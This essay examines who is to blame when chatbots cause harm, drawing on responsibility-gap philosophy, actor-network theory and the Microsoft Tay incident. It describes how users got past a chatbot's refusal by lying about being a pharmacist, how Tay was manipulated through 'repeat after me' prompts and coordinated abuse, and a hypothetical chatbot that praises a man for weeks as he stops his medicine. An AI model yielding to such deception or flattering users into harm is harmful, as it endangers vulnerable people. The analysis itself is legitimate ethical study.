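Foreseeing misuse does not by itself make a company responsible for it. Knife makers know that some buyers will stab people, but we don't usually blame them, because no sensible change to a kitchen knife would prevent it. Chair makers know that people stand on chairs, and we expect them to make chairs strong enough for that. A chatbot company is closer to the chair maker when a safeguard that was easy to add would have prevented the harm. It can also respond while the misuse is happening, which a knife maker can't do.

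### Terms of use and behaviour documents

Companies rely on terms of use to show that users accepted certain limits and risks, but many users never read them. In August 2026 federal judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to enforce a clause in Grok's terms against Austin Skaggs, a user who was suing xAI over privacy. PPC Land reported that the notice on the sign-up page was in grey text at the bottom of a black screen, well away from the buttons. xAI had called it "a prominent banner". The judge found that Skaggs did not have reasonably conspicuous notice and so could not have agreed to the terms.

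That ruling concerned where Skaggs could sue, and it depended on the layout of two screens. Courts have enforced the terms of xAI and its affiliates in other cases, including two in which the plaintiffs conceded seeing the terms. Still, the point also applies to moral responsibility, because breaking a rule that a user never saw reveals little about what the user knew. A refusal during a conversation gives much better notice, because users see it when they make the request.

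Terms of use matter even less for people who never used the chatbot. xAI argues that three of the class-action plaintiffs accepted X's terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. The fourth, who is not alleged to be an X user, alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor. An agreement between xAI and her father could not make her responsible for the risk.

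AI companies also publish documents on how their models should behave. These affect the user's share of responsibility because they set out how much control users are supposed to have. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks the instructions its models receive, with OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from users. Users can still change a great deal about how the models behave, because OpenAI wants to "maximize steerability". Since OpenAI deliberately lets users steer its models, it cannot treat steering in itself as misuse.

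The ranking decides which instructions the model should follow. It also bears on who is to blame when the model follows a bad one, though it doesn't settle the question. OpenAI reserves its highest level mostly for prohibitions that no user may override, including rules against causing direct physical harm. If a user's false story gets the model to break one of these rules, the user may have done wrong, but the model has also failed by OpenAI's own standard.

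The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also lists "harmful instructions" among the risks the company must manage, and its examples include a model giving self-harm instructions because a user asked. Adam Raine had died six months earlier, so this version cannot show what OpenAI foresaw while he was using ChatGPT, but it would make it hard for the company to argue in later cases that such use was unforeseeable. In August 2026 OpenAI revised the document to clarify how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company evidently expects its models to cope with at least some untrue statements.

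Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes a similar document that it calls a constitution. An essay in Lawfare objects that this document keeps ultimate authority with Anthropic while leaving the implications for users "thinly specified". If that is fair, the constitution is a weak basis for shifting blame to users. People can hardly take on a responsibility that nobody has explained to them, especially when the company has the final say over how its model treats their instructions.

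### Children and people in crisis

A fifteen-year-old who tells a chatbot they are an adult knows they are lying, as does one who uses a borrowed identity card to buy alcohol. Being able to lie convincingly doesn't show mature judgement about what the lie gets them, which is why we expect the shop to check. Teenagers still bear some responsibility, and one who uses a chatbot to make sexual images of a classmate does a serious wrong. But when the teenager is the one harmed, the lie is a poor reason to excuse a company that knows many of its users are young.

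Blame is harder to assign when a user is ill, because evading a safeguard may be part of the illness it is meant to address. Casinos that let problem gamblers ban themselves face a similar difficulty. A gambler who returns under a false name acts deliberately, but an addicted gambler is likely to do this. The casino has a good excuse if it checked identities properly and was fooled by an excellent forgery, but not if it never checked. A chatbot company that presents its safeguards as protection for people in crisis should likewise expect some of those people to resist them.

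Many people with a mental illness make sound decisions about their own lives, and treating every sign of distress as a loss of responsibility would be insulting. It would also push companies to refuse sensitive questions from adults who have good reasons to ask. An adult who understood the risk and was thinking clearly keeps a large share of the responsibility for getting around a chatbot's refusal, whatever their diagnosis. But the company usually can't tell from a few messages whether a user is thinking clearly, and after a death a court may not be able to tell either.

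### Blame in the medicine case

If the man who said he was a pharmacist understood the danger, he is mainly responsible for getting the schedule. He knew the chatbot had refused, and he lied about his profession and his purpose. D and P can fairly answer that he withheld the most important fact, but their answer is weaker if any lie would have worked as well as his.

He is responsible in a different way from a Grok user who undresses a stranger. Nobody else came to harm, so there is little point in condemning him. The lie mostly weakens his own complaint, since a well-informed adult who tricks a chatbot into giving him a schedule has little reason to object that it gave him one.

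He has a much better complaint about the three weeks of praise, which his story about the leaflet does not explain. The praise may also have made it harder for him to reconsider, which would make him less responsible for carrying on. If his illness had already impaired his judgement when he told the lie, he is much less responsible for the schedule too, and his position is close to that of the gambler who came back under a false name.

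## The case that some harms leave nobody fully to blame

If illness had clouded the man's judgement when he claimed to be a pharmacist, he deserves little blame for what followed. Suppose D and P had also taken every reasonable precaution. He would still have ended up in hospital after three weeks of praise that no sensible friend would have given him, and it would be hard to say who was to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems due although nobody meets the conditions for it.

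### Matthias's argument

The former programmer Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines would make such cases more and more common. John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, has called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times (2023), but philosophers are still arguing about it. In outline, the argument runs:

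1. People can be to blame for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it meets in use, so its maker cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. The person using the machine cannot predict or control everything it does either.
4. The machine itself cannot bear the blame.
5. So some of the harm that such machines do is nobody's fault.

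Matthias leaves the fourth premise unstated because he is interested in the people involved. He also argues that the conclusion is a problem. Nobody is to blame for many accidents, and society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. But if machines keep doing things for which we would expect someone to answer, our rules for assigning blame conflict with our sense of justice.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. By describing what the machine will do, the manufacturer hands control to the operator. If a candle burns a house down during normal use, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. But no manual can describe what a machine will do if it changes with experience. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting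 for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since installation, and that errors are a necessary part of how it learns.

Chatbots fit the argument less neatly than the lift does. Most of them do not change their parameters in use, so the developer can test the same model that people will talk to. Matthias also worries about machines that act out of their makers' sight, whereas a chatbot's platform hosts every conversation. But his point that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it does apply. Developers can only try inputs and see what happens, and no amount of testing covers everything users might type over hundreds of messages. The second premise is therefore true of chatbots if it means that developers cannot predict each reply.

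Matthias's argument depends on whether blame requires that sort of prediction. In a footnote, he considers the objection that makers can predict errors statistically, and replies that knowing how well 97% of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. His reply overlooks that a developer can control the odds of harmful replies without choosing any of them, as in Hilbert's comparison with a die. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that a commander using autonomous weapons may still control the risk of a particular harm without controlling the harm itself. If control over risk is enough for blame, a company's inability to foresee each reply doesn't excuse it. Matthias's argument then covers only the harms that remain after a company has reduced the risk as far as anyone could reasonably ask.

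Matthias replies that a maker may have had no safer system to offer, and that society can't do without learning machines for jobs such as medical diagnosis and traffic control. That may be true of a hospital's diagnostic software, but it is much less convincing for an artificial friend, which a company could make less flattering or decide not to sell. Matthias no longer seems willing to excuse companies. He told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

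### When the blame does not add up

A responsibility gap can exist even when someone is to blame. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under our theories and how much we should assign according to our strong intuitions. One of its examples is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual whose fault seemed serious enough to match the disaster.

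Chatbots can cause harm in the same way. A tester skips one kind of conversation, a designer makes the character slightly too warm, a manager puts off an upgrade to the monitoring software, and a user tells a small lie. Each deserves mild criticism, but together their faults lead to a death. If the tester, designer and manager work for one company, we can blame the company for letting small faults pile up, as most people would blame the ferry company. It is harder to find anyone whose blame matches the harm when the faults belong to separate firms that each behaved fairly well.

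The survey also reports a test from Himmelreich that separates responsibility gaps from bad luck. A gap exists only if something with at least a minimal capacity to act does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been responsible. A flood fails the test because it isn't an agent. A chatbot that praises a sick man for giving up his medicine easily meets the last condition, since a human who did that would be responsible, and this helps to explain why people look for someone to blame.

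### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the one they call the culpability gap. An example would be a chatbot's harmful reply, late in a very unusual conversation, that neither a careful developer nor a careful platform could have foreseen. They see this gap as a new version of the problem of many hands, which AI makes worse by adding a system that even its designers struggle to understand. They argue that the gap matters partly because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful.

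The moral accountability gap concerns the ordinary duty to explain ourselves to one another. Suppose a father asks a company's engineers why their chatbot told his daughter to stop seeing her friends. They can describe how they trained it, but they may not know why it wrote that.

Public officials have a stricter duty to explain their decisions to citizens, and when AI hinders this, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the result a public accountability gap. Utah's partnership with the prescription-renewal service Doctronic could create one. If the software wrongly renewed a prescription and state officials could only pass the complaint to the company, nobody answerable to voters could explain what had happened.

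The active responsibility gap concerns forward-looking responsibility, the duty to prevent future harm. It exists when the people who build or run a system don't realise they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. For example, a product manager at a companion app might judge each update by how long people keep chatting, and sincerely believe that someone else is responsible for users' health.

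This last gap often removes the first, because if the product manager neglected an obvious duty, somebody is to blame for the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar point about a car company's manager who knowingly puts a vehicle with unpredictable behaviour on public roads, though they are less sure about engineers, who have less say in such decisions. The four gaps also need different remedies. For example, publishing a chatbot's conversation logs could give a family the explanation it wanted, but there could still be nobody to blame. *Responsibility Gaps* criticises the scheme for grouping the four together.

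Some philosophers accept that culpability gaps will occur and see nothing wrong with them. Simpson and Müller point out that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper care, and that we tolerate this. They would accept blameless harm from AI as long as its makers keep failures as rare as is technically feasible and share the risks fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the hard part is deciding what counts as proper care. If engineers decide, they may honestly conclude that nobody was at fault when the public would disagree. Courts faced this problem with doctors, and have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion of what was negligent. Bridge builders have long-established standards, but chatbot companies still set many of their own, so a company's statement that it met its standards is weak evidence that a harm was blameless.

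### Promises with nobody behind them

A chatbot can let people down without injuring them. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this creates a separate kind of responsibility gap. Speech acts are things people do by speaking, such as stating, promising or ordering. Someone who promises to mow a neighbour's lawn owes it to that neighbour, who can complain about a broken promise in a way that a stranger can't. Similarly, someone who tells you something false owes you in particular an apology or an excuse. When a chatbot writes "I promise", the user reads words that normally create an obligation, but nobody seems to have that obligation.

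Löhr accepts only part of the popular view that a chatbot is a proxy through which the company or its engineers speak. He thinks it holds for purchases but fails for most other conversation. If you order chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. For other conversation, he imagines a future Alexa that takes about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner asks it to switch the oven on at six and it agrees, but the food is still cold when the owner gets home. Amazon had warned that the device would make mistakes while it learned, and its technicians find nothing wrong. Löhr thinks that Amazon would have to answer for racist remarks, or for a device that never improved, but that it never promised this owner anything about this meal.

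Löhr sees two ways out. We can widen our idea of responsibility so that chatbots can bear some of it, which he prefers, or we can deny that chatbots really speak. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) defends the denial, arguing that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations and therefore cannot understand minds. Löhr objects that we would then have no words for what chatbots do. But Mallory's account gives us some by treating chatbot text as a prop in a game of make-believe. When an actor promises marriage on stage, the audience can describe what happened even though the actor is not engaged.

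The oven example also assumes a device that keeps changing itself in ways Amazon cannot correct. Current chatbots mostly adapt through stored notes and earlier messages, which the platform can edit or limit. A company can also have obligations to a user even if the chatbot's words are not its own. If a companion chatbot tells a lonely user that it will always be there, the platform has invited that person to rely on the chatbot, and it decides whether the service will still exist next month. The platform can also stop its chatbot from promising things it cannot do, such as fetching help.

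The company can't supply the sincerity that a chatbot's promise lacks. A user who feels betrayed may want an apology from whoever made the promise, which is different from the company apologizing for its product. Löhr is right that this is a loss, but it doesn't excuse the company when someone relies on a chatbot's promise and gets hurt.

### Too many people to answer

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harm from AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. One of his examples is an incident in which Alexa encouraged a ten-year-old girl to do something dangerous with an electric plug. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, a duty to explain yourself to the people you have harmed and to acknowledge your part in the harm. He holds that people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they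 were not at fault.

Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. We would think the driver callous if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and some assurance that he was taking care. Kiener argues that the engineers, testers, executives and users of an AI system are in the same position when it harms someone. A person who contributed only a little to the harm may have a weaker duty to answer for it, but still has one.

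Kiener therefore rejects the premise that responsibility requires control over the outcome. But someone who is answerable in his sense may be entirely blameless, so he does not show that blame does not require control. He replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why we would still need blame, except where their answers reveal a fault. That may satisfy someone hurt by pure bad luck, but it is less likely to satisfy a family whose loss came from several small faults, each too minor to deserve much blame.

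The account is still useful for chatbots. A company could not refuse to explain a harmful conversation merely because it had done nothing wrong, and it usually has the records to do so. Kiener worries that holding everyone answerable would be impractical and that singling out a few would be unjust. These worries are less troubling for chatbots than for self-driving cars, since a family can start with the developer and the platform and let them explain what their staff and suppliers did. Users fit the account less well. A man who follows a chatbot's advice and injures himself helped to cause the injury, but it is odd to say he owes himself an explanation.

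### An older dispute about blame

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) describe much of the debate as "old wine in new bottles". They trace it to a disagreement that grew out of a 1962 essay by the philosopher Peter Strawson. One view is that facts about people, such as how much control they had, settle whether they are responsible, and we should blame them only if those facts justify it. The other is that people are responsible because of our practices of holding them responsible, which include resenting them and demanding explanations. In the papers they examined, everyone who believed in responsibility gaps took the first view.

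The two philosophers take no side on whether responsibility gaps exist. Their diagnosis shows that Matthias's premise about control assumes the first view, though it does not refute any of his premises. Someone who holds the second view can reject the premise about control and say that our practices will adapt to chatbots, as they have adapted to other things. Daniel Tigard argues along these lines.

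The practice-based view is not much help with a case that has already happened, because our practices are unsettled. Some people resent OpenAI, some resent careless users, and some are angry with the chatbot. A common practice can also be mistaken. If most people began to blame small children as they blame adults, the children still wouldn't deserve it. Defenders of the view usually answer that the blame must also be fitting. But to decide whether resentment of a chatbot company is fitting, we soon have to ask again what the company knew and could have controlled.

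### Replacing the idea

Other critics would give up the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing it with two concepts, the epistemic responsibility gap, where it is difficult to find out who is to blame, and control misalignment, where control is not distributed as it should be. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) had already called the older concept incoherent and a distraction from control. An earlier paper by the same pair, *The risks of autonomous machines*, argues that when an autonomous machine does harm, either nobody deserves blame or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators.

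These critics can accept that makers do not control everything a machine does. They deny that this creates a gap in blame, because people can be to blame for building or approving a machine that is too risky. If everyone kept the risk acceptably low, they deny that any blame is missing.

This reply mostly succeeds for chatbots. Much of the argument over the Raine case concerns facts that records and testimony could establish, such as whether any employee saw the messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged. Such evidence could never fill a true responsibility gap. The idea of misaligned control also describes a common weakness of chatbots. If a chatbot can guide someone through a dangerous decision but accepts any story about who is asking, its influence over people exceeds its ability to recognise when it should hold back. A company can fix that weakness before anyone settles who was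 to blame for an earlier harm.

The reply is weaker where several firms each made a small mistake. They are all indirectly to blame, but that blame may still seem too little for the harm. It could seem so even if we knew every fact about the case, so the problem isn't just uncertainty.

### Whether steering widens the gap

Matthias says that programmers of learning machines give up some control to the environment, including the people who use the machines. In his lift example, the environment is office traffic, which has no intentions, but a chatbot user can intend harm. When someone knowingly uses a chatbot to undress a stranger in a photo, as some Grok users did, there is no gap in responsibility, however unpredictable the model was.

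When users don't understand how their messages steer a chatbot, they influence its replies without the knowledge that would make them responsible for the result. On Matthias's account, operators take over responsibility for a machine when they receive its manual, because they can learn from it how the machine will behave. Chatbots come with terms of use, but nothing tells users that fifty gloomy messages may make the fifty-first reply gloomier, or that the model may go on building on a small lie long after they have forgotten telling it. Their steering also makes the conversation harder for the company to predict, which partly excuses the company. If the user is also a child or seriously ill, their age or illness excuses them, and the responsibility gap can widen.

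How far the gap in blame widens depends on how good the company's excuse is. If any sensible tester would have tried the same steering, the company has no excuse, so it is to blame when the user is innocent. A gap opens only when the steering was innocent and very hard to anticipate. The most plausible examples are long conversations that drift gradually, because each message can look harmless. But companies now know that long conversations can go wrong, so this excuse weakens as more cases come to light.

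People too eager to find someone to blame may also settle on the user, because they can read the user's messages but can't see the company's decisions about training and testing. A lie in those messages is easy to find but may explain only a small part of what happened.

### The medicine case when everyone took care

The invented case contains a responsibility gap only if several facts, all unknown, are true. D would need to have tested its model with people who falsely claimed a profession, and to have made the weakness as rare as it reasonably could. P would need to have had sensible monitoring that missed this conversation through bad luck. The man would need to have been too ill to understand what he was doing.

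Even then, if the man's lie would have fooled a careful pharmacist, the schedule was simply a misfortune, since a human who gave the same answer would not have been to blame. But a human friend who praised him for three weeks would certainly have been at fault. If nobody at D or P was at fault, the praise is the best candidate in the case for a gap in responsibility.

This case is not a very good example of a harm that leaves nobody fully to blame. P offered the chatbot as a friend and had three weeks of messages to notice that a man was stopping his medicine. Even with reasonable care, P could have missed this once or twice, but it is hard to see how P could have missed it every day. On most versions of the facts, then, somebody is still to blame for the chatbot's praise.

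The case does contain a great deal of uncertainty, most of which D and P could clear up. The man doesn't know what D tested or whether P's software flagged him. Under Kiener's account, he is entitled to ask, and both companies would owe him an answer even if it cleared them of blame.

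## Actor-network theory and Microsoft's Tay

Matthias and most of his critics look at the company, the user and the machine separately, and ask whether any of them had enough control to deserve blame. Actor-network theory instead traces an event to a network of people and things, and describes both in the same terms. The French sociologist Bruno Latour and several colleagues developed it in the 1980s to study science and technology. A researcher applying the theory to the medicine case would ask how a man, a chatbot, two companies and a false story about a leaflet together produced a schedule that none of them would have produced alone.

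### Latour's gun and speed bump

Latour (1999), in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, uses the American gun debate to argue that the one who acts is the citizen and the gun combined, a "citizen-gun". Gun control campaigners say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people do. In Latour's account, the campaigners believe that carrying a gun can turn a law-abiding citizen into a criminal, while the Association believes that the gun only speeds up what its owner would have done anyway. Latour thinks both sides are wrong to treat the person and the gun as fixed before they come together. Someone who only wanted to injure an enemy may want to kill once they are holding a gun, and the gun changes from an object in a drawer to a weapon pointed at somebody.

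He calls this change of aims translation. A person has a goal, cannot reach it alone, and takes a detour through something or someone else. Sometimes the detour leads back to the original goal, in which case the thing was just a tool. Latour thinks the combination more often ends up with a goal that neither part had at the start. He uses "goal" loosely, since for an object it means what engineers would call its function. He also prefers the word "actant" to "agent" because it sounds less odd when applied to a gun.

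People can also hand a task over to an object, which Latour calls delegation. His example is a speed bump on a university campus. A sign relies on drivers' concern for the students, whereas the bump makes them slow down to protect their own suspension. The engineers have given part of a police officer's job to a strip of concrete, which stays in the road after they have gone home. In an earlier essay about a door, Latour suggests judging how much an object contributes by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without doors, they would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again every time they went out.

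Latour concludes from such examples that action belongs to the whole association of people and things. A plane cannot fly passengers anywhere without pilots, airports and ticket counters, so he writes that "Boeing 747s do not fly, airlines fly." He also concludes from the gun example that "Responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants." This is hard to dispute if he means causal responsibility, but applying it to moral responsibility would make the gun partly to blame for a murder.

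### How Tay turned racist

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company gave Tay the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24 and wanted it to entertain people of about that age. Tay praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted the game developer Zoe Quinn, who had already faced a campaign of online harassment. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. By then it had posted more than 93,000 tweets, according to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016).

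Like Matthias's office lift, and unlike most current chatbots, Tay kept learning from its users. The lawyer Matt Scherer wrote that Tay at first only repeated offensive remarks and later produced them without anyone goading it (Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*). But many of the worst posts involved no learning, because users told Tay to "repeat after me" and dictated the words. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that users also sent Tay pictures of Hitler, because it could circle a face in a photograph and add a caption.

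Accounts differ on whether Microsoft built in Tay's ability to repeat whatever users asked it to. One report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has done harm, states that it did, while another says that this is not publicly known. Microsoft has less of an excuse if it did, because a company that builds such a function can easily predict what some people will ask for. A habit that Tay picked up from users would have been harder to foresee.

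Some users came to Tay through 4chan, an anonymous message board known for pranks and deliberate offence. A few hours after the launch, someone there posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Twitter made this worthwhile because Tay's replies were public. People shared screenshots of the most shocking ones, and others saw them and joined in.

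Neff and Nagy argue that where Microsoft released Tay greatly affected what happened. Microsoft had built Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce, a chatbot with 20 million registered users, mainly on Chinese social networks, where it had caused no comparable scandal. They note that those networks were less public than Twitter. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because language, law and censorship also differ between China and the United States, and much of what the article reports about XiaoIce comes from Microsoft staff.

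Microsoft had taken some precautions. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* notes that the company had given Tay prepared replies on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Microsoft also said it had filtered the public data it used to build Tay, but it seems to have done little to filter what Tay posted after the launch. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert quoted in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016), suggested three simple measures: a list of banned words, a narrower range of replies, or human moderators for the first few days.

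Microsoft also had warnings from other companies' experience. Ingram recalls that in 2015 the website Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot to tweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. NDTV describes a 2014 bot that learned from players of an online guessing game and went wrong in a similar way. Anyone who had looked into these cases could have predicted roughly what would happen to Tay, though not the exact words it would post.

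Latour's idea of translation fits Microsoft and some of Tay's users better than it fits the organisers on 4chan. Microsoft wanted to amuse young people and study conversation, but it insulted Quinn in public, which is a good example of a combination producing something its maker never wanted. Users who came to chat and stayed to see how far Tay would go may also have changed their aims. But the organisers on 4chan wanted racist tweets and got them, so for them Tay was close to a simple tool. Latour's test with the door shows what they gained from it. Without Tay, they would have had to post the slurs from their own accounts, to a smaller audience and without Microsoft's name attached.

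### Microsoft's three explanations

Microsoft changed its explanation twice in two days. On Thursday it said that Tay was a machine learning project, that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns", and that it was making adjustments to Tay. Later statements focused on users. In one, published in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

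On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets from Tay", as quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Lee accepted responsibility for failing to foresee the abuse, but described it as a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. He also said that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent, according to BBC's *Tay*. Tay was back online on 30 March, and Microsoft soon had to remove it again.

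Each explanation focuses on a different part of the same network. The Thursday statement about learning made the tweets sound like a normal part of the bot's development, and the one about users made Microsoft sound like a victim. Lee's apology was the most complete of the three because it mentioned both the users and the weakness they exploited, and it was the only one in which Microsoft admitted a failing of its own.

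### How the public and the press explained Tay

Neff and Nagy studied how people understood Tay, not why it became abusive. They collected 1,000 tweets by different users about Tay's behaviour or abilities, all posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared their interpretations to catch blind spots.

Neff and Nagy found two broad reactions to Tay. Some people saw it as a victim, a naive creature that reflected an ugly society. In this view, people had all the power and used it badly. One wrote that it takes a village to raise a child, but that if the village is Twitter, the child becomes a racist troll. Others saw Tay as a threat, a technology that people had lost control of, and compared it to the killer machines of the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy find neither explanation satisfying. They do not report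 how common each reaction was.

Neff and Nagy call their alternative "symbiotic agency". It extends to technology the psychologist Albert Bandura's concept of "proxy agency", in which people get others to act on their behalf. Users act through a chatbot, and the chatbot needs users to do anything, so what it does depends on both. Symbiotic agency differs from Latour's account mainly in its emphasis on expectations. Microsoft thought of Tay as a fun companion, while many users treated it as a test of what humanity is really like, and people who see a chatbot as a test will use it differently. This is plausible, but the tweets are weak evidence for it because they record what people thought about Tay, often after the damage was done, and not why its abusers behaved as they did.

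Journalists also had to choose whom to hold responsible. Scherer noticed within days that most headlines blamed the trolls and not the designers, although many of the articles said that Microsoft should have seen the problem coming. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) studied the coverage more systematically in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, using 56 news stories in Spanish and English from thirteen online newspapers, including El País, The Guardian and Wired. Three people coded each story for its main angle, whom it held responsible and whom it presented as harmed, and their coding agreed closely.

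| | Share of the 56 stories |
|---|---|
| Named Twitter users as responsible | 40% |
| Named Microsoft as responsible | 17% |
| Presented Tay as the injured party | 33% |
| Presented women or ethnic and religious minorities as the injured party | 12% |

The last two rows are perhaps the most striking. About a third of the stories treated Tay as something like a mistreated child, and far fewer considered the people its tweets insulted. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press largely adopted Microsoft's version of events. They point out that a third of the stories described an organised attack, as Lee had, and that 21% repeated remarks from a speech by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. But journalists may have described an attack simply because there was one. The sample is also small, favours newspapers popular in Spain, and starts in April, after the first rush of headlines.

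Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues argue that everyone who took part shares responsibility for Tay's behaviour, but that only Microsoft must account for it, both by answering for what happened and by preventing a repeat. In their view, users should answer for the messages they sent to Tay but not for the ones Tay posted.

This conclusion is too generous to some users. Someone who dictates a slur for Tay to repeat word for word has done much the same as someone who paints it on another person's wall. The conclusion is more convincing for what Tay learned gradually. Scherer points out that a bot may pick up bad behaviour from thousands of small remarks by many people, some of whom meant no harm or did not know that it was learning from them. It would be unfair to blame any one of them for the result.

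### Why a network does not settle blame

The main objection to actor-network theory is that listing everything that contributed to an event does not settle who is to blame. The network behind Tay's tweets includes the 4chan organisers, Tay's ability to repeat users' words, Twitter's public replies and Microsoft's decision to launch without moderators. Latour holds that responsibility must be shared among them, but he does not explain how to measure the shares. His theory therefore leaves us with the same problem as causal responsibility did in the Therac-25 case. Luciano Floridi later proposed a rule for sharing responsibility across a network.

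Describing people and things in the same terms can also hide differences that matter for blame. The 4chan organisers knew what a racial slur means and chose to spread it, while Tay understood nothing. Microsoft could have switched Tay off at any moment, which no user could do. Latour observes that a university chancellor who sees cars slowing down need not care whether the drivers are worried about students or about their cars' suspension. Blame, unlike traffic management, depends on such motives. A user who got Tay to repeat a slur to warn Microsoft about the flaw would deserve much less blame than one who did it to hurt people, even if the tweets were identical.

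The theory can also suit powerful companies. If a corporation, a teenager and a word filter are all simply actants, it is easy to conclude that the network caused the harm, which in practice means that nobody has to answer for it. A related criticism in *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* is that Latour's analysis of delegation makes people more aware of how technology affects them but ends up equating that influence with ethics, when most of us expect ethics to judge the influence as well. Latour does think that technology matters morally, and in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) he calls techniques a source of "morality and politics". But the fact that a speed bump can make drivers behave well doesn't settle whether it is fair to put one there.

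Latour has a partial answer. He denies that he wants to treat people like objects or to erase the differences between them. He wants an inquiry to end with the division into subjects and objects, not start with it. His method can even show who held power. He writes that the speed bump is "full of engineers and chancellors and lawmakers", and tracing Tay's parts in the same way leads back to the Microsoft staff who chose its functions, its filters and its launch date. Neff and Nagy quote the sociologist Edwin Sayes, who makes a similar point that, strictly speaking, we can talk of an object's own agency only if we ignore all the people and things behind it. These replies show that the theory is good for gathering facts about an incident. Judging the people involved still requires some other standard, such as what they knew and could have changed.

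### From description to duty

In *Tools for a Forward-Looking Responsibility*, the philosopher Katinka Waelbers (2011) uses the theory to work out what people should do before anything goes wrong. She adds moral practices to the network. These are shared activities, such as teaching or nursing, from which people learn what counts as doing well. In her view, technology affects behaviour by changing people's reasons for acting. It can alter what they notice, what options they have and what they think is right. People can still make their actions their own, so they can take responsibility for how a technology will influence others.

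Waelbers gives an example from traffic planning. Residents of a wealthy neighbourhood complain about traffic, and the city council asks a civil servant to solve the problem. He has barriers built across their streets. Drivers then detour through a poorer area, where accidents kill children at play. Nobody intended or foresaw this, and Waelbers thinks that looking for a culprit afterwards may be less useful than fixing the streets. But she does not want planners to think they can build whatever they like and see what happens. The civil servant should have asked where the drivers would go, and what life was like for the families who lived there.

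Waelbers calls this social role responsibility, and contrasts it with merely doing the tasks in a job description. It requires people to think about their place in society, imagine how others might use what they make, and consider the customs of the people it will affect. Tay's designers would have had to study how people on Twitter already treated one another, and especially how they treated women like Quinn. Users have this responsibility too, though Waelbers accepts that people with more information sometimes have more of it.

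This improves on a bare description because it gives each person in the network something to do, but it works less well as a standard for blame. Waelbers herself leaves open how much reflection we can demand of busy people, and whether they should risk their jobs over it. A company could also discuss its social role thoughtfully and still release a dangerous chatbot. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), computer ethicists who studied Tay, are more definite about who owes what. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, they argue that developers take on an extra burden of care when they let the public interact with software that changes as it learns.

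### The medicine case as a network

Actor-network theory is useful for the medicine case because it shows which of the chatbot's actions made the most difference. If we imagine that the chatbot did not exist, as with Latour's door, the man would have had to get his schedule by deceiving a human pharmacist, which is difficult but possible. He would also have needed a friend who knew that he was giving up a prescribed medicine and praised him for it over three weeks without once telling him to see a doctor. Few people have such a friend, so the praise is the chatbot's most distinctive contribution, and investigators of a real incident might do well to look at it first.

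Delegation helps explain why the safeguard failed. D had delegated only part of a pharmacist's caution to the model's refusal, and the man got around it by lying, as a driver might steer around a speed bump that doesn't span the road. P had likewise delegated only part of a friend's role, which included the warmth and constant attention but not the worry.

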